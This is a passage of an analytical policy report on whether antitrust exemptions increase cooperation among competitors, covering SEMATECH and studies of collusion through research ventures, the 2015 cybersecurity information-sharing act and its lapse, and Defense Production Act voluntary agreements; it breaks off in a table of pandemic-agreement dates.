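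Even a precise estimate of the effect of SEMATECH membership would not isolate the effect of antitrust relief. Joining gave a firm legal protection, subsidized research and daily contact with competitors' engineers, and required it to pay dues. The 1984 act also applied to every chip company, and because the model adjusts for conditions in each year, it would remove any effect the act had on the industry as a whole. SEMATECH never operated with only the subsidy or only the act, so its members' experience can't show what either would have done alone.

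The end of the subsidy comes closest to separating its effect from that of the legal protection. Federal funding stopped in 1996, while the legal protection continued. According to Flamm and Wang, members then paid more than they had before. By then, at least, the cooperation was worth its full cost to them. However, continuing an organization with a track record is easier than starting one, and members might have continued without the act as well.

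Legal protection also did not stop members from leaving SEMATECH. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, all complaining about the direction of the research. They had joined to develop better manufacturing processes, but SEMATECH was giving a growing share of its budget to equipment suppliers.

### What a change in cartel policy revealed

Research ventures can help competitors collude. Engineers and managers get regular occasions to talk, and members learn about each other's costs and plans. If one member cuts its prices, the others can withhold access to the shared laboratory. Registering a research project does not give a cartel legal immunity, but it might help conceal the collusion.

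Some firms have belonged to both a research venture and a cartel. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron avoided criminal fines by seeking amnesty. Sovinsky points out that these companies had joined various research ventures, including SEMATECH. This overlap alone is weak evidence that the ventures helped the firms collude. Makers of a standard product have good reasons to do research together and good opportunities to fix its price, so some overlap is likely even if the ventures played no part in the cartel.

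Sovinsky therefore used a more indirect test she had developed with the economist Eric Helland. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency program for cartel members much more generous. A company that confessed before any investigation had begun would now automatically escape criminal charges, as would its directors and employees. A company could also qualify after an investigation had started. Only the first to come forward received full amnesty, which gave each cartel member a reason to confess before the others. In late 1994 the department extended leniency to individuals who confessed on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

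The change made it riskier to join a cartel but did not affect the scientific benefits of joint research. If companies formed ventures only for the research, they should have kept joining them as before. If the ventures also helped them collude, joining should have become less attractive, especially where the members together dominated a market.

To measure that dominance, Sovinsky added up the squared market shares of the venture's members and divided by the same sum for the whole industry. In an industry of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to 3,000. A venture between the two largest firms scores 2,500/3,000, or 0.83, and a venture between the two smallest firms scores 500/3,000, or 0.17. A venture that includes every firm in the industry scores 1.

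She applied the test to ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 in industries with a history of antitrust suits. The policy change reduced the average probability of joining a venture by 41 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among petroleum refiners. The ranges around these averages are wide, from 21 to 90 percent for computers and semiconductors. The working-paper version of *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* reported an average drop of 30 percent. These figures measure changes in firms' willingness to join, not the share of ventures that were fronts for cartels. A venture with real scientific value can still lose a member that would not have joined without the chance to collude.

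The test's weakness is that other things changed in the same years. Federal grants shrank and American high-technology firms recovered, and either change could have made joint ventures less attractive. Sovinsky notes that Congress also extended the act to production in 1993, but that should have encouraged firms to join, which would make her result stronger. The timing of the filings is harder to reconcile with her explanation. New registrations in electrical equipment, computers and petroleum all rose in 1995, after both changes to the leniency program. Her model follows each firm's decision to join, so firms could have become less likely to join even as registrations rose, if the new ventures had fewer members. Government delays also blurred the dates of some notices. Still, 1995 was the record year for new registrations, which one would not expect if fear of leniency had driven companies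 away.

Even if her numbers are right, the drop in joining could have an innocent explanation. Fines rose steeply along with the new policy. The largest before 1995 was $6 million, and the average after 1996 was higher than that. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell an honest client to meet with competitors less often, since an employee of another company could accuse everyone present. In that case, joining fell because antitrust risk discouraged lawful research. The study would then support the premise of the 1984 act, that fear of antitrust law reduces useful cooperation, even though she reads it as evidence of collusion.

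### What happened to members' market shares

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) examined what companies did after they joined a research venture. A firm whose venture lowers its costs will usually cut its price or produce more, and take customers from firms outside the venture. A firm that colludes with its partners will restrict output to raise the price, and outsiders will pick up some of the lost sales. Under the assumptions of the model, a fall in members' market share therefore means that collusion outweighed any efficiency gain. The test needs no data on prices or costs, which companies rarely disclose.

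The three economists began with 785 ventures registered from 1985 through 1999 and matched 1,013 of the member companies to financial data. They separated firms that met at least one direct competitor in a venture from those that met none. They also counted how many competitors a firm met across all its ventures, because looking at one venture at a time can understate the contact. In 1999, for example, Chevron met at most 5 of its 31 competitors in any one venture but 9 in total.

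The table gives the estimated change in market share, added up over the year of participation and the two that follow.

| Type of participation | Change in market share, percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Any registered venture | +0.2 (0.6) |
| Ventures without a direct competitor | +3.4 (2.0) |
| Ventures with a direct competitor | −0.2 (0.6) |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4 (0.8) |
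| Medium network of competitors | −0.9 (0.5) |
| Large network of competitors | −2.8 (1.4) |

On average, registered ventures had no clear effect on market share, even when they were among competitors. Signs of collusion appear in the largest quarter of competitor networks, where firms were connected to an average of 39 percent of their industry. Duso and colleagues estimate that these signs begin when a network includes about 18 percent of a firm's direct competitors. The gain for ventures without competitors is less certain than they claim. They call it significant at the 5 percent level, but an estimate of 3.4 with a standard error of 2.0 is not significant at that level in the usual two-sided test.

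Large groups are hard to manage, so the lost market share might reflect inefficiency rather than collusion. Duso and colleagues checked this by examining large networks of firms that did not compete, and found that those firms gained market share. This weakens the inefficiency explanation, but the comparison assumes that competitors are no harder to organize than other partners. Competitors may hold back their best people and ideas, which would make a large network of them less productive even without any agreement on prices.

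The benefits may also have gone to outsiders. SEMATECH at first gave its members a year's exclusive use of the equipment it helped develop, but it dropped that rule in 1991. Other American chip companies could then buy the improved machines without having paid dues. When a venture's results spread this freely, its members pay for the work while their competitors catch up. The members' market shares could then fall even though customers were better off, and the test would wrongly indicate that customers were worse off.

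Struggling firms may also be the most likely to seek help from competitors. The chip makers formed SEMATECH because they were losing ground. Duso and colleagues tried to correct for this by using each company's earlier patents, size and market share to predict whether it would join a venture. The correction works only if those earlier facts are not otherwise connected with later changes in market share. The researchers found no such connection for patents in industries without registered ventures, which is reassuring, although those industries may differ from those where ventures were common.

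Other evidence supports the suspicion of collusion but does not prove it. Sovinsky cites a 1988 study by Scott, who examined all the filings from an 18-month period and found that the ventures' collaboration may have made markets less competitive. She also cites a controlled experiment by Suetens (2008), in which cooperating on research made it easier for participants to collude on price. The experiment avoids the problem of struggling firms choosing to join, but its participants did not risk the fines or prison terms that real managers do.

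The leniency study and the market-share study both take their ventures from the register. The market-share study counts a company in an unregistered alliance as an outsider, even if it met the same competitors every month. The results may therefore be informative about joint ventures among rivals, but they cannot show that the 1984 act made collusion more common than it would have been if the same firms had worked together without registering.

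## The 2015 cybersecurity act and the sharing of threat information

A company that finds new malicious software on its network can help its competitors by telling them what to look for. The warning might contain a fragment of the software's code or the internet address the attack came from. Sending it costs far less than joining a research venture, but the sender gains little because most of the benefit goes to companies the attacker has not reached yet. Even a slight legal worry might therefore stop a company from sending it, so one would most expect antitrust relief to increase cooperation in sharing this kind of information.

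### The antitrust agencies' position in 2014

Some companies were reluctant to share threat information, especially with competitors, because they had received advice that it might raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission responded with the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, which said the agencies did not believe antitrust law "is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

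The agencies explained how they would apply the rule of reason. Companies nearly always share threat information to protect their networks, which is a legitimate purpose. The information is also technical, such as a threat signature, a string of data that identifies one piece of malicious software. If a company learns which computers are flooding a competitor's website with junk traffic, it can block them from its own. Sharing this information does not help companies coordinate prices or output. The agencies added that antitrust problems could still arise if companies used an exchange as a cover for fixing prices.

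The agencies had one precedent to cite, the Justice Department's October 2000 review of a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the energy industry. Energy companies would exchange good security practices and information about weaknesses in their systems, and perhaps later about attacks in progress. They would not discuss equipment prices or recommend particular vendors. The department replied that it did not intend to challenge the plan, and that cheaper security might benefit consumers. It had cleared similar exchanges in 1998, when companies were repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999.

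By 2014 the institute's plan was still the only cybersecurity exchange the department had reviewed. The lack of other requests is only weak evidence that antitrust fears were uncommon. If such fears had been blocking many projects, more companies might have asked for a letter, but some lawyers may have decided from the reply to the institute that clients with similar plans didn't need their own. Others may have thought a letter useless because it would not stop a private suit. The department later cleared a second exchange, a platform called TruSTAR, because it fit the 2014 statement and could lower its members' security costs, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Will Not Challenge Cyber Security Data Sharing Platform*.

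Company lawyers welcomed the 2014 FTC and DOJ policy statement but did not expect much from it. Venable's client note, *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014), warned that it might not lead to substantially more sharing. The statement gave no protection from liability, and the desire for that protection was one of the main reasons companies had supported legislation. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, noted that companies could still be liable under privacy laws. Another firm's alert, *FTC and DOJ Release Guidance on Antitrust Implications of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2014), described antitrust as one of several legal risks that concerned industry.

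Like other agency guidance, the statement could not stop a private suit. Its general reasoning also came largely from the guidelines that the agencies later withdrew, so guidance alone would have given companies less to rely on after 2024.

### What the 2015 act protects

Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. (The act is often called "CISA 2015," but it is separate from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also known as CISA.) The act contains an antitrust exemption and several other protections. They cover different risks, and some apply only when a company shares information with the government, but people often refer to them all as "liability protection."

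The antitrust exemption is in section 1503 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. Under it, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. An indicator is information that describes or identifies a threat, and a defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces one, such as a rule that blocks traffic from a certain address. The exemption also covers companies that help each other investigate or stop an attack. Companies do not have to register or wait for approval, and no government body has to take part.

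The exemption is narrow. Under section 1507 of the U.S. Code, the act does not permit competitors to fix prices, divide markets, organize boycotts, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. The exemption covers roughly the technical sharing that the agencies had already called harmless in 2014. It mainly made that assurance binding on courts and private plaintiffs. The act also overrides state laws that restrict the activities it authorizes.

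A separate provision, section 1505, requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the act. This might cover, for example, a suit by a customer who complains that a warning revealed personal data, or by a business whose website was wrongly reported as malicious. Companies that monitor their own networks under the act get the same protection.

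Section 1505 is worded so broadly that it seems to bar private antitrust suits over shared indicators as well. If so, a company that only exchanges indicators would have much of its antitrust protection even without the exemption, and the exemption would matter mainly for companies that help each other respond to an attack, since section 1505 does not mention such help. This overlap makes it hard to attribute any increase in sharing to antitrust relief, even if one could show that the act as a whole caused it.

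The act also protects information that companies give to the government. Such information is exempt from public-records requests, and a company does not lose a legal privilege or trade secret by handing it over. Agencies generally may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, although they may draw on it when writing new rules on cyber threats. Participants must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Recent inspector general reviews found no violations of the privacy rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025).

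| Provision | Risk to the company | Sharing between companies | Sharing with the federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | Antitrust suits and prosecution | Covered | Not covered |
| Protection from suits | Lawsuits over sharing or receiving | Covered | Covered, usually if sent through the Department of Homeland Security |
| Exemption from disclosure | Public-records requests | Not covered | Covered |
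| Privilege and trade secrets | Loss of legal protection by sharing | Not covered | Covered |
| Limits on regulatory use | Agencies using the information against the company | Not covered | Covered |

A company that shares threat information with a competitor benefits mostly from the first two protections in the table, while one that shares it with the government benefits from the last four. Only the protection from suits applies to both. For instance, the antitrust exemption does not help a bank that is worried about its regulator.

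Companies do not register to use the 2015 cybersecurity act's antitrust exemption, so no public list shows which ones have used it. Researchers can count the ventures that filed under the 1984 research act, but the figures people usually cite for the 2015 act come from a government system that serves a different purpose.

### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

The act required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to build a system for receiving threat information from outside the government. CISA, a part of the department, has run this system, called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since 2016. A participant signs an agreement and connects its own server to CISA's. CISA then automatically passes indicators from one participant to the others, naming the source only if it has consented. Participation is voluntary and free.

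*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, is the most detailed account and gives the yearly figures below. "Non-federal" participants include companies, state and local governments, foreign partners and industry sharing centers. The last column is the sum of indicators and defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Non-federal participants | Items shared (millions) |
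|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The number of non-federal participants more than tripled between 2016 and 2020, then fell by almost two-thirds by 2024. The antitrust exemption was in force throughout, so it cannot explain either change. It may still have kept participation higher every year than it would otherwise have been. The figures include no year without the exemption, so they cannot rule that out.

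The volume of indicators depended heavily on a few contributors. A federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators left in 2022, and its departure accounts for nearly all of the fall from 2021. Antitrust law has no bearing on a federal agency's decision to stop sharing. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators in AIS's public collection, which is open to all participants, and 83 percent of those in the collection for federal agencies.

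The 2024 total probably also counts many indicators twice. It is the sum of the public collection (about 5.0 million), the federal collection (5.3 million) and a much smaller third one. The platform accounted for about 4.4 million indicators in each of the two large collections, which suggests that it sent the same indicators to both. Without that platform, the public collection would have held about 545,000 indicators in 2024, compared with about 514,000 in 2023. The federal collection would have grown more, from about 525,000 to 900,000. The tenfold rise in the total is therefore weak evidence that the typical company was sharing more.

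However, counting the platform as a single contributor understates how many organizations were involved, because it passes its customers' data to AIS through one connection. An industry sharing center may likewise represent many companies but count as one participant. If ten companies dropped their own connections and received the same indicators through a center, the number of participants would fall even though no company had stopped sharing.

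The inspector general criticized CISA for not doing enough to recruit participants. An earlier review had recommended a strategy for recruiting and keeping them, which CISA began developing in September 2024 but had not finished. CISA officials also described problems with the information. Participants said they could handle the volume but had trouble finding the indicators relevant to their industry, and some preferred smaller sets of data prepared for their sector. CISA had added a score to each indicator so participants could filter out likely false alarms.

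Technical problems may also have driven some participants away. CISA introduced a new version of AIS in March 2022 and shut down the old one in May 2023. Officials said that makers of security products did not consistently support the new data formats, which made the indicators harder to use. The number of non-federal participants fell from 117 to 71 between 2022 and 2023. Some may have dropped out because they failed to move to the new version, though the inspector general did not draw that connection.

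None of these causes involves antitrust law, which is modest evidence against the idea that antitrust risk kept participation low. It is only modest because the officials were mostly answering questions about barriers between federal agencies, which do not face antitrust suits for sharing with one another. Companies' own views are scarcer. The inspector general's staff asked 135 participants for their opinion, and 10 replied, all of them private organizations. Those the staff interviewed found AIS useful, but participants who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

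The act also forbids federal agencies to withhold indicators from an organization because it has supplied none. A company can therefore connect to AIS and receive everything that others send without sharing anything itself. Removing the legal risk of sharing does not give such a company a reason to start. The ban on withholding does not apply to private groups, which can require their members to contribute.

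### Sharing between competitors

AIS figures mainly measure sharing through the government, while the antitrust exemption protects sharing between companies. Two banks that warn each other directly may rely on the exemption every day and never appear in the AIS figures. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the act requires them to use the department's system. Companies that share with the government can also send an email or fill in a web form instead of connecting to AIS. AIS participation could therefore fall even as sharing between rivals rises.

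Growth in AIS would not show that the exemption worked, either. In its November 2025 report, the Congressional Research Service wrote that AIS mostly distributes indicators from government agencies, which need no antitrust protection to send warnings to companies. The report's description of AIS does not fit the 2024 figures, but it fits the earlier period when one federal participant was supplying millions of indicators. The department had also begun work on AIS under other legal powers before the act passed, so the system's existence does not depend entirely on the act.

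Better evidence would come from the groups in which companies share information with each other, many of which existed before the exemption. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission noted in 2014 that companies were already exchanging threat information informally, through agreements and through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which serve particular industries. The agencies wrote in their summary that "much" of this sharing was already taking place, but in the body of the statement they wrote only "some." Companies had found ways to cooperate under ordinary antitrust law, as some had done with joint research before 1984.

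As with those early research ventures, this does not show that legal protection was unnecessary. Some companies may have waited for a statute, and others that already belonged to a center may have shared only their least sensitive information until the act passed.

Measuring the additional cooperation would require knowing how many useful warnings the members exchanged before and after December 2015. The comparison would also have to account for the growth in cyberattacks, which the agencies already described as increasingly common and sophisticated in 2014, because companies under heavier attack have more to report and more reason to read others' warnings. Counts of messages would be misleading, since one timely description of an attack may be more useful than thousands of stale internet addresses.

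Firms also have commercial reasons not to share threat information. A security company sells its knowledge of threats, so sharing it may help a competitor improve its product. A bank that reports an attack may worry that its customers will find out. The antitrust exemption removes neither concern, but private groups can reduce both by choosing their members and setting confidentiality rules.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence, and is one of the few people who can see how companies respond to changes in the law. He has described what happened after the act's protections became uncertain in 2025.

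### The lapse of autumn 2025

Congress wrote the act to expire on September 30, 2025, and did not renew it in time. The lapse allowed a test that the AIS figures did not, because companies lost the exemption while most of their other reasons for sharing stayed the same. If the exemption had been sustaining a large amount of cooperation, some of it should have stopped.

The protections lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, as Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports, citing CISA's guidance. The November law that ended a government shutdown extended the act through January 30, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025). After the second lapse, Congress extended the act through September 30, 2026. The House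 then voted 370 to 48 on September 1 for a funding bill that moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions*. The Senate had already passed the bill.

Many people expected the first lapse to reduce sharing. The law firm Goodwin warned in *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025), an alert from the second week, that the lapse could have a chilling effect. eSecurity Planet's *CISA 2015 Lapse Leaves US Cybersecurity Exposed* quoted Nathaniel Jones, an executive at the security company Darktrace and a former CISA section chief, who predicted that a long lapse would weaken the industry's ability to share indicators in real time. CISA officials had told the inspector general before the lapse that the volume of indicators in AIS would probably fall.

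The Congressional Research Service went further, writing that without the act's explicit permission, companies' ability to exchange threat information and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse." It did not say how likely this was, and no such collapse had occurred when it published the report, just after the first lapse ended.

About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that sharing between companies and the government was "holding steady," which he credited to CISA's reputation and long-standing relationships (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). His statement is more credible than it would be from an opponent of renewal, because he wanted Congress to renew the act for ten years and a report of falling participation would have helped his case. But he also had some reason to present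 his agency's partnerships as strong, and he gave no figures.

AIS stayed open during the lapse. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that DHS had announced in advance that it would keep the system running. Companies lost their legal protection but could still share through AIS, which makes the lapse a cleaner test of that protection than if the government had also shut AIS down.

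Daniel's evidence covers sharing between companies more directly. In October 2026 he said he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. His comment covers a whole year, and short extensions kept the act in force for most of it. It is also one person's impression, but he would probably have noticed if his members had largely stopped sharing.

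Daniel more readily named the effects of other changes in Washington. CISA was sending out fewer alerts, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology was adding context to only some of the software vulnerabilities it catalogued. He attributed both to reduced staffing and funding. For companies that depend on federal warnings, a smaller CISA budget may matter more than a brief gap in antitrust protection.

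The predicted fall in sharing was not visible during the first lapse. This is evidence against the strongest claim for the exemption, that cooperation would quickly break down without it. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent repeal.

Companies had good reason to expect a short gap. The White House and members of both parties wanted to renew the act, and senators had introduced a bill that would retroactively protect sharing during the shutdown. A company deciding in October whether to warn a competitor might have judged that Congress would probably protect it eventually. It would have been more careful if it had expected the protection to end permanently.

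The act also continues to protect anything a company did before it expired. A plaintiff could not use the lapse to sue over earlier exchanges, so companies did not need to rush to dissolve their existing groups. Only information shared during the lapse, which lasted about six weeks, was unprotected. The agencies had also said in 2014 that such sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and only a very cautious company would have expected a lawsuit over a few weeks of technical warnings.

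Habit may have mattered too. By 2025 many companies had spent years building automated connections and learning whom to trust. The exemption might have helped them start sharing, even if they no longer needed it to continue. Daniel's remark about new organizations is consistent with this. If he is right, the harm from uncertainty would appear slowly, as groups never formed or companies never joined, and surveys of existing members would miss it.

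A useful study would compare how many new members joined sharing groups before, during and after the period of uncertainty. It would also count indicators sent to the government separately from those exchanged directly. The public statements about the lapse include neither analysis. They also cannot separate the effect of the antitrust exemption from that of the act's other protections, because Congress let them all lapse on the same day.

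### Which protection companies wanted back

Comments by companies and their lawyers on the lapse give some indication of which protections they valued. Goodwin emphasized protection from liability and from loss of privilege, which it thought made sharing with the government feasible. Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, listed the antitrust exemption among the protections that companies could no longer rely on, along with the exemption from public-records requests and the protection from suits. Neither firm singled out antitrust as the most important loss.

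The campaign to renew the act has had the same emphasis. MeriTalk reported that in November 2026, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill, citing liability protection and legal certainty as incentives for sharing. Their members included banks, airlines, energy companies and hospitals. For a hospital, a privacy suit or a public-records request may be a more obvious danger than an antitrust suit by another hospital. Similarly, companies in 2014 wanted a broader statute even after the antitrust agencies had reassured them.

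Some people use the word "liability" to include antitrust. Roll Call, for instance, describes the act as giving companies "liability protections, including from antitrust law." So an association that asks for liability protection may want the antitrust exemption as well. Companies also had no reason to rank the protections, because they were asking Congress to renew the whole act. The statements suggest that antitrust was rarely the main concern, but they do not show that companies would have been content without the exemption.

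Some newer projects may depend on the act more than the older exchanges did. In July 2026, several industry associations warned House leaders that another lapse would endanger GOLD EAGLE, a Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software vulnerabilities. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the associations wrote that the administration had made clear that the project relied on the act's protections. Lobbying letters tend to present the worst case, but losing legal protection would probably do the most damage to a new clearinghouse, because it has no established practice to fall back on.

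A dispute over social media, which has little to do with antitrust, has blocked a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, wants any long extension to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House included an extension through 2035 in its defense bill, but the Senate had not agreed by early November 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described a standoff that had by then lasted more than a year. Companies deciding whether to join a new sharing group in those months could count on the exemption only until December 11.

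## Defense Production Act agreements from the Korean War to nuclear fuel

The 2015 cybersecurity act lets companies exchange warnings without permission, but its antitrust exemption covers little else. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 covers broader cooperation but requires government approval and supervision. Companies that join a voluntary agreement under Section 708 can plan production together or decide which customers receive scarce goods, conduct that courts might otherwise treat as illegal per se.

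Congress passed the act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It has since widened the act's definition of national defense to include natural disasters, terrorism and the protection of critical infrastructure, so officials could use section 708 in a pandemic. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) lists section 708 among four sections with no expiry date. Companies therefore do not face the uncertainty that surrounded the cybersecurity act in 2025, at least until their own agreement runs out.

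### How a voluntary agreement comes into force

The statute gives the power to the President, who has delegated it to the heads of several federal departments. Toto, Sigillito and Gidley (2020), in *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*, call the procedure "cumbersome." It has six main steps.

1. The government finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness for it.
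2. An official who will sponsor the agreement sends the Attorney General a proposal, with its purpose, the facts behind it and the likely participants. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chair and decides whether talks with industry may begin.
3. The sponsor and the companies draft the agreement at meetings that are normally open to the public. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC's chair must attend.
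4. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chair again and must find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement would reasonably serve the purpose.
5. The companies carry out the agreement, usually through a "plan of action" for a particular task. Each plan needs its own finding from the Attorney General. The sponsor must call or approve every meeting in advance, and a government employee must be present.
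6. The companies keep records and show them to the government on request. The agreement ends after five years unless the government extends it.

The Attorney General may therefore review a project three times before any company can act on it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the act's use across the government, wrote the detailed rules in 1981 and had not updated them by 2023.

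The supervision also limits the protection. If two distributors met for dinner after an official meeting and agreed on who would supply which hospitals, they would probably have no defense, because no official had approved the discussion.

### From immunity to a defense in court

In 1950 Congress gave companies immunity for any act or omission that the President requested under a voluntary agreement. In 1975 it replaced the immunity with a statutory defense that required a company to prove it had acted in good faith. A Senate report on the change argued that Congress should grant antitrust immunity only in narrow terms.

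Good faith is hard to prove because it concerns motives. A manufacturer that shared its production schedules at the government's request might have had to convince a jury, years later, that it had not also hoped to keep prices up. Congress removed the requirement in 1991, and a House report that year called it "unique, vague and unreasonably difficult."

A company must now prove that it followed section 708, the government's rules and the terms of the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), it must also prove that it did not act for the purpose of violating antitrust law. But the statutory text, which Toto and colleagues reproduce, puts that burden on the opposing party. This matters to a company's lawyers because motive was the hardest thing to prove under the 1975 version.

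Section 708 also provides a defense against suits for breach of contract. A distributor that diverted masks from a regular customer to a hospital in greater need could use this defense if the customer sued. Some companies may value it more than the antitrust defense, so even a company that joined an agreement for legal protection may not have been worried about antitrust law.

### Thirty agreements in the first year

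Within a year of the act's passage, the government had approved 30 voluntary agreements, including some with manufacturers of tanks, artillery shells and tactical trucks. Toto and colleagues take this figure from a 1953 law-journal article, which cites a November 1951 speech by Attorney General J. Howard McGrath. The count is therefore third-hand, and it does not show how many companies took part.

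Recent use of voluntary agreements has been far lower. *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, covers seven departments over fiscal years 2018 to 2024, during which they created one new voluntary agreement. The decline doesn't by itself show that companies lost interest once Congress weakened the immunity.

| Period | Protection | Who must prove the company's motive | Known new agreements |
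|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | Immunity for acts the President requested | Nobody | 30 in the first year |
| 1975–1991 | Defense in court | The company | One for shipping |
| Since 1991 | Defense in court | The plaintiff | One each for shipping, the pandemic and nuclear fuel |

The record between 1951 and 2018 is thin, so the last column may omit some agreements. Even if it is complete, the war explains the pattern at least as well as the immunity does. In 1950 the government was rearming quickly, and the original act also let the President ration consumer goods, set wages and prices, and seize property. Companies that depended on military contracts had good reason to cooperate when officials asked.

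Immunity may also have been worth less to those companies than it appears. The usual private plaintiff in an antitrust case is a customer who paid too much, but the main customer for tanks and artillery shells was the government, which had requested the cooperation. An excluded supplier could still have sued, but the risk of a lawsuit was probably smaller than for companies selling to the public. In a 2009 account cited by Neenan and Nicastro, a federal advisory council said that companies had used voluntary agreements to solve production problems and standardize weapon designs. Such technical work is less likely to provoke a lawsuit than an agreement on price.

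The two explanations imply different numbers of agreements after the Korean War. Congress let four of the act's seven titles lapse in 1953, including those on seizing property and on controlling prices and wages, but it left the immunity in place until 1975. If immunity was the main attraction, the government and industry should have kept making agreements at a high rate until then. If mobilization was the cause, the number should have dropped soon after 1953. A yearly count would do much to settle the question, but the history by Toto and colleagues skips from 1951 to 1975.

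The available evidence from later years favors mobilization over legal protection as the explanation for these agreements. The stricter defense in force in the 1980s, which required companies to prove good faith in court, did not deter shipping companies from entering a voluntary agreement. The easier defense introduced in 1991 did not bring a rush of new agreements, but this evidence is weaker because the Soviet Union collapsed that year, reducing the need to prepare for a major war.

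The government also has less need to ask competitors to plan together when it can put its own orders first or pay for a new factory. According to GAO, from fiscal 2018 through 2024 the departments placed over 2.5 million priority ratings, which require a supplier to fill a government order ahead of others. The Defense Department puts these ratings on all its procurement contracts. The departments also made 222 investments, worth about $3.2 billion, to sustain or expand production.

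Five of the seven departments told GAO that they had not used voluntary agreements because they had other ways to coordinate with industry or were still considering how best to use the agreements. GAO does not report that any of them blamed the weaker legal protection, though companies might have given different reasons than officials did. The loss of immunity may have had some effect, but the decline can be explained without it.

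### The shipping agreements

Two voluntary agreements have lasted for decades. The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement covers cargo transport, and the Voluntary Tanker Agreement covers tankers, including ships that can refuel others. The Maritime Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, runs both with the military's transport command. Each year it invites shipping companies to join, and the government has renewed both agreements every five years.

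The shipping agreements are meant to guarantee the military enough ships if the country mobilizes for war. Transportation officials told GAO that the agreements had been useful because they regularly brought industry and government together to plan. In a war, competing shipping lines might have to divide up routes and cargo, which could look like an illegal division of markets if they did it on their own. The antitrust defense may therefore be more valuable to them in an emergency than in peacetime planning.

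The repeated renewals suggest that the companies and the government find the arrangement worth the modest burden it imposes. But shipping companies might have met with the Defense Department even without legal protection, because those that want military business have an obvious reason to attend.

### The pandemic agreement arrives late

The COVID-19 pandemic seemed to suit section 708 well. Hospitals were short of masks and gowns, and a few large distributors knew where the stock was. Under ordinary antitrust law, those distributors risked liability if they discussed with each other who should get it. On March 27, 2020, President Trump authorized his health and homeland security secretaries to seek voluntary agreements for medical supplies, and FEMA drew one up. The dates below come mainly from FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) and its later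 notices.

| Date | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2020 | Trump authorizes agreements | 0 |
| May 21, 2020 | FEMA holds a public meeting on its draft | 55 |
| July 31, 2020 | Attorney General makes the required finding | 126 |
| August 17, 2020 | FEMA publishes the approved agreement | 143 |
| December 8, 2020 | First plan of action, for protective equipment | 256 |
| May 28, 2021 | Plans for drugs, test kits, medical devices and medical gases | 427 |
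| February 7, 2022 | Plan for transporting medical supplies | 682 |

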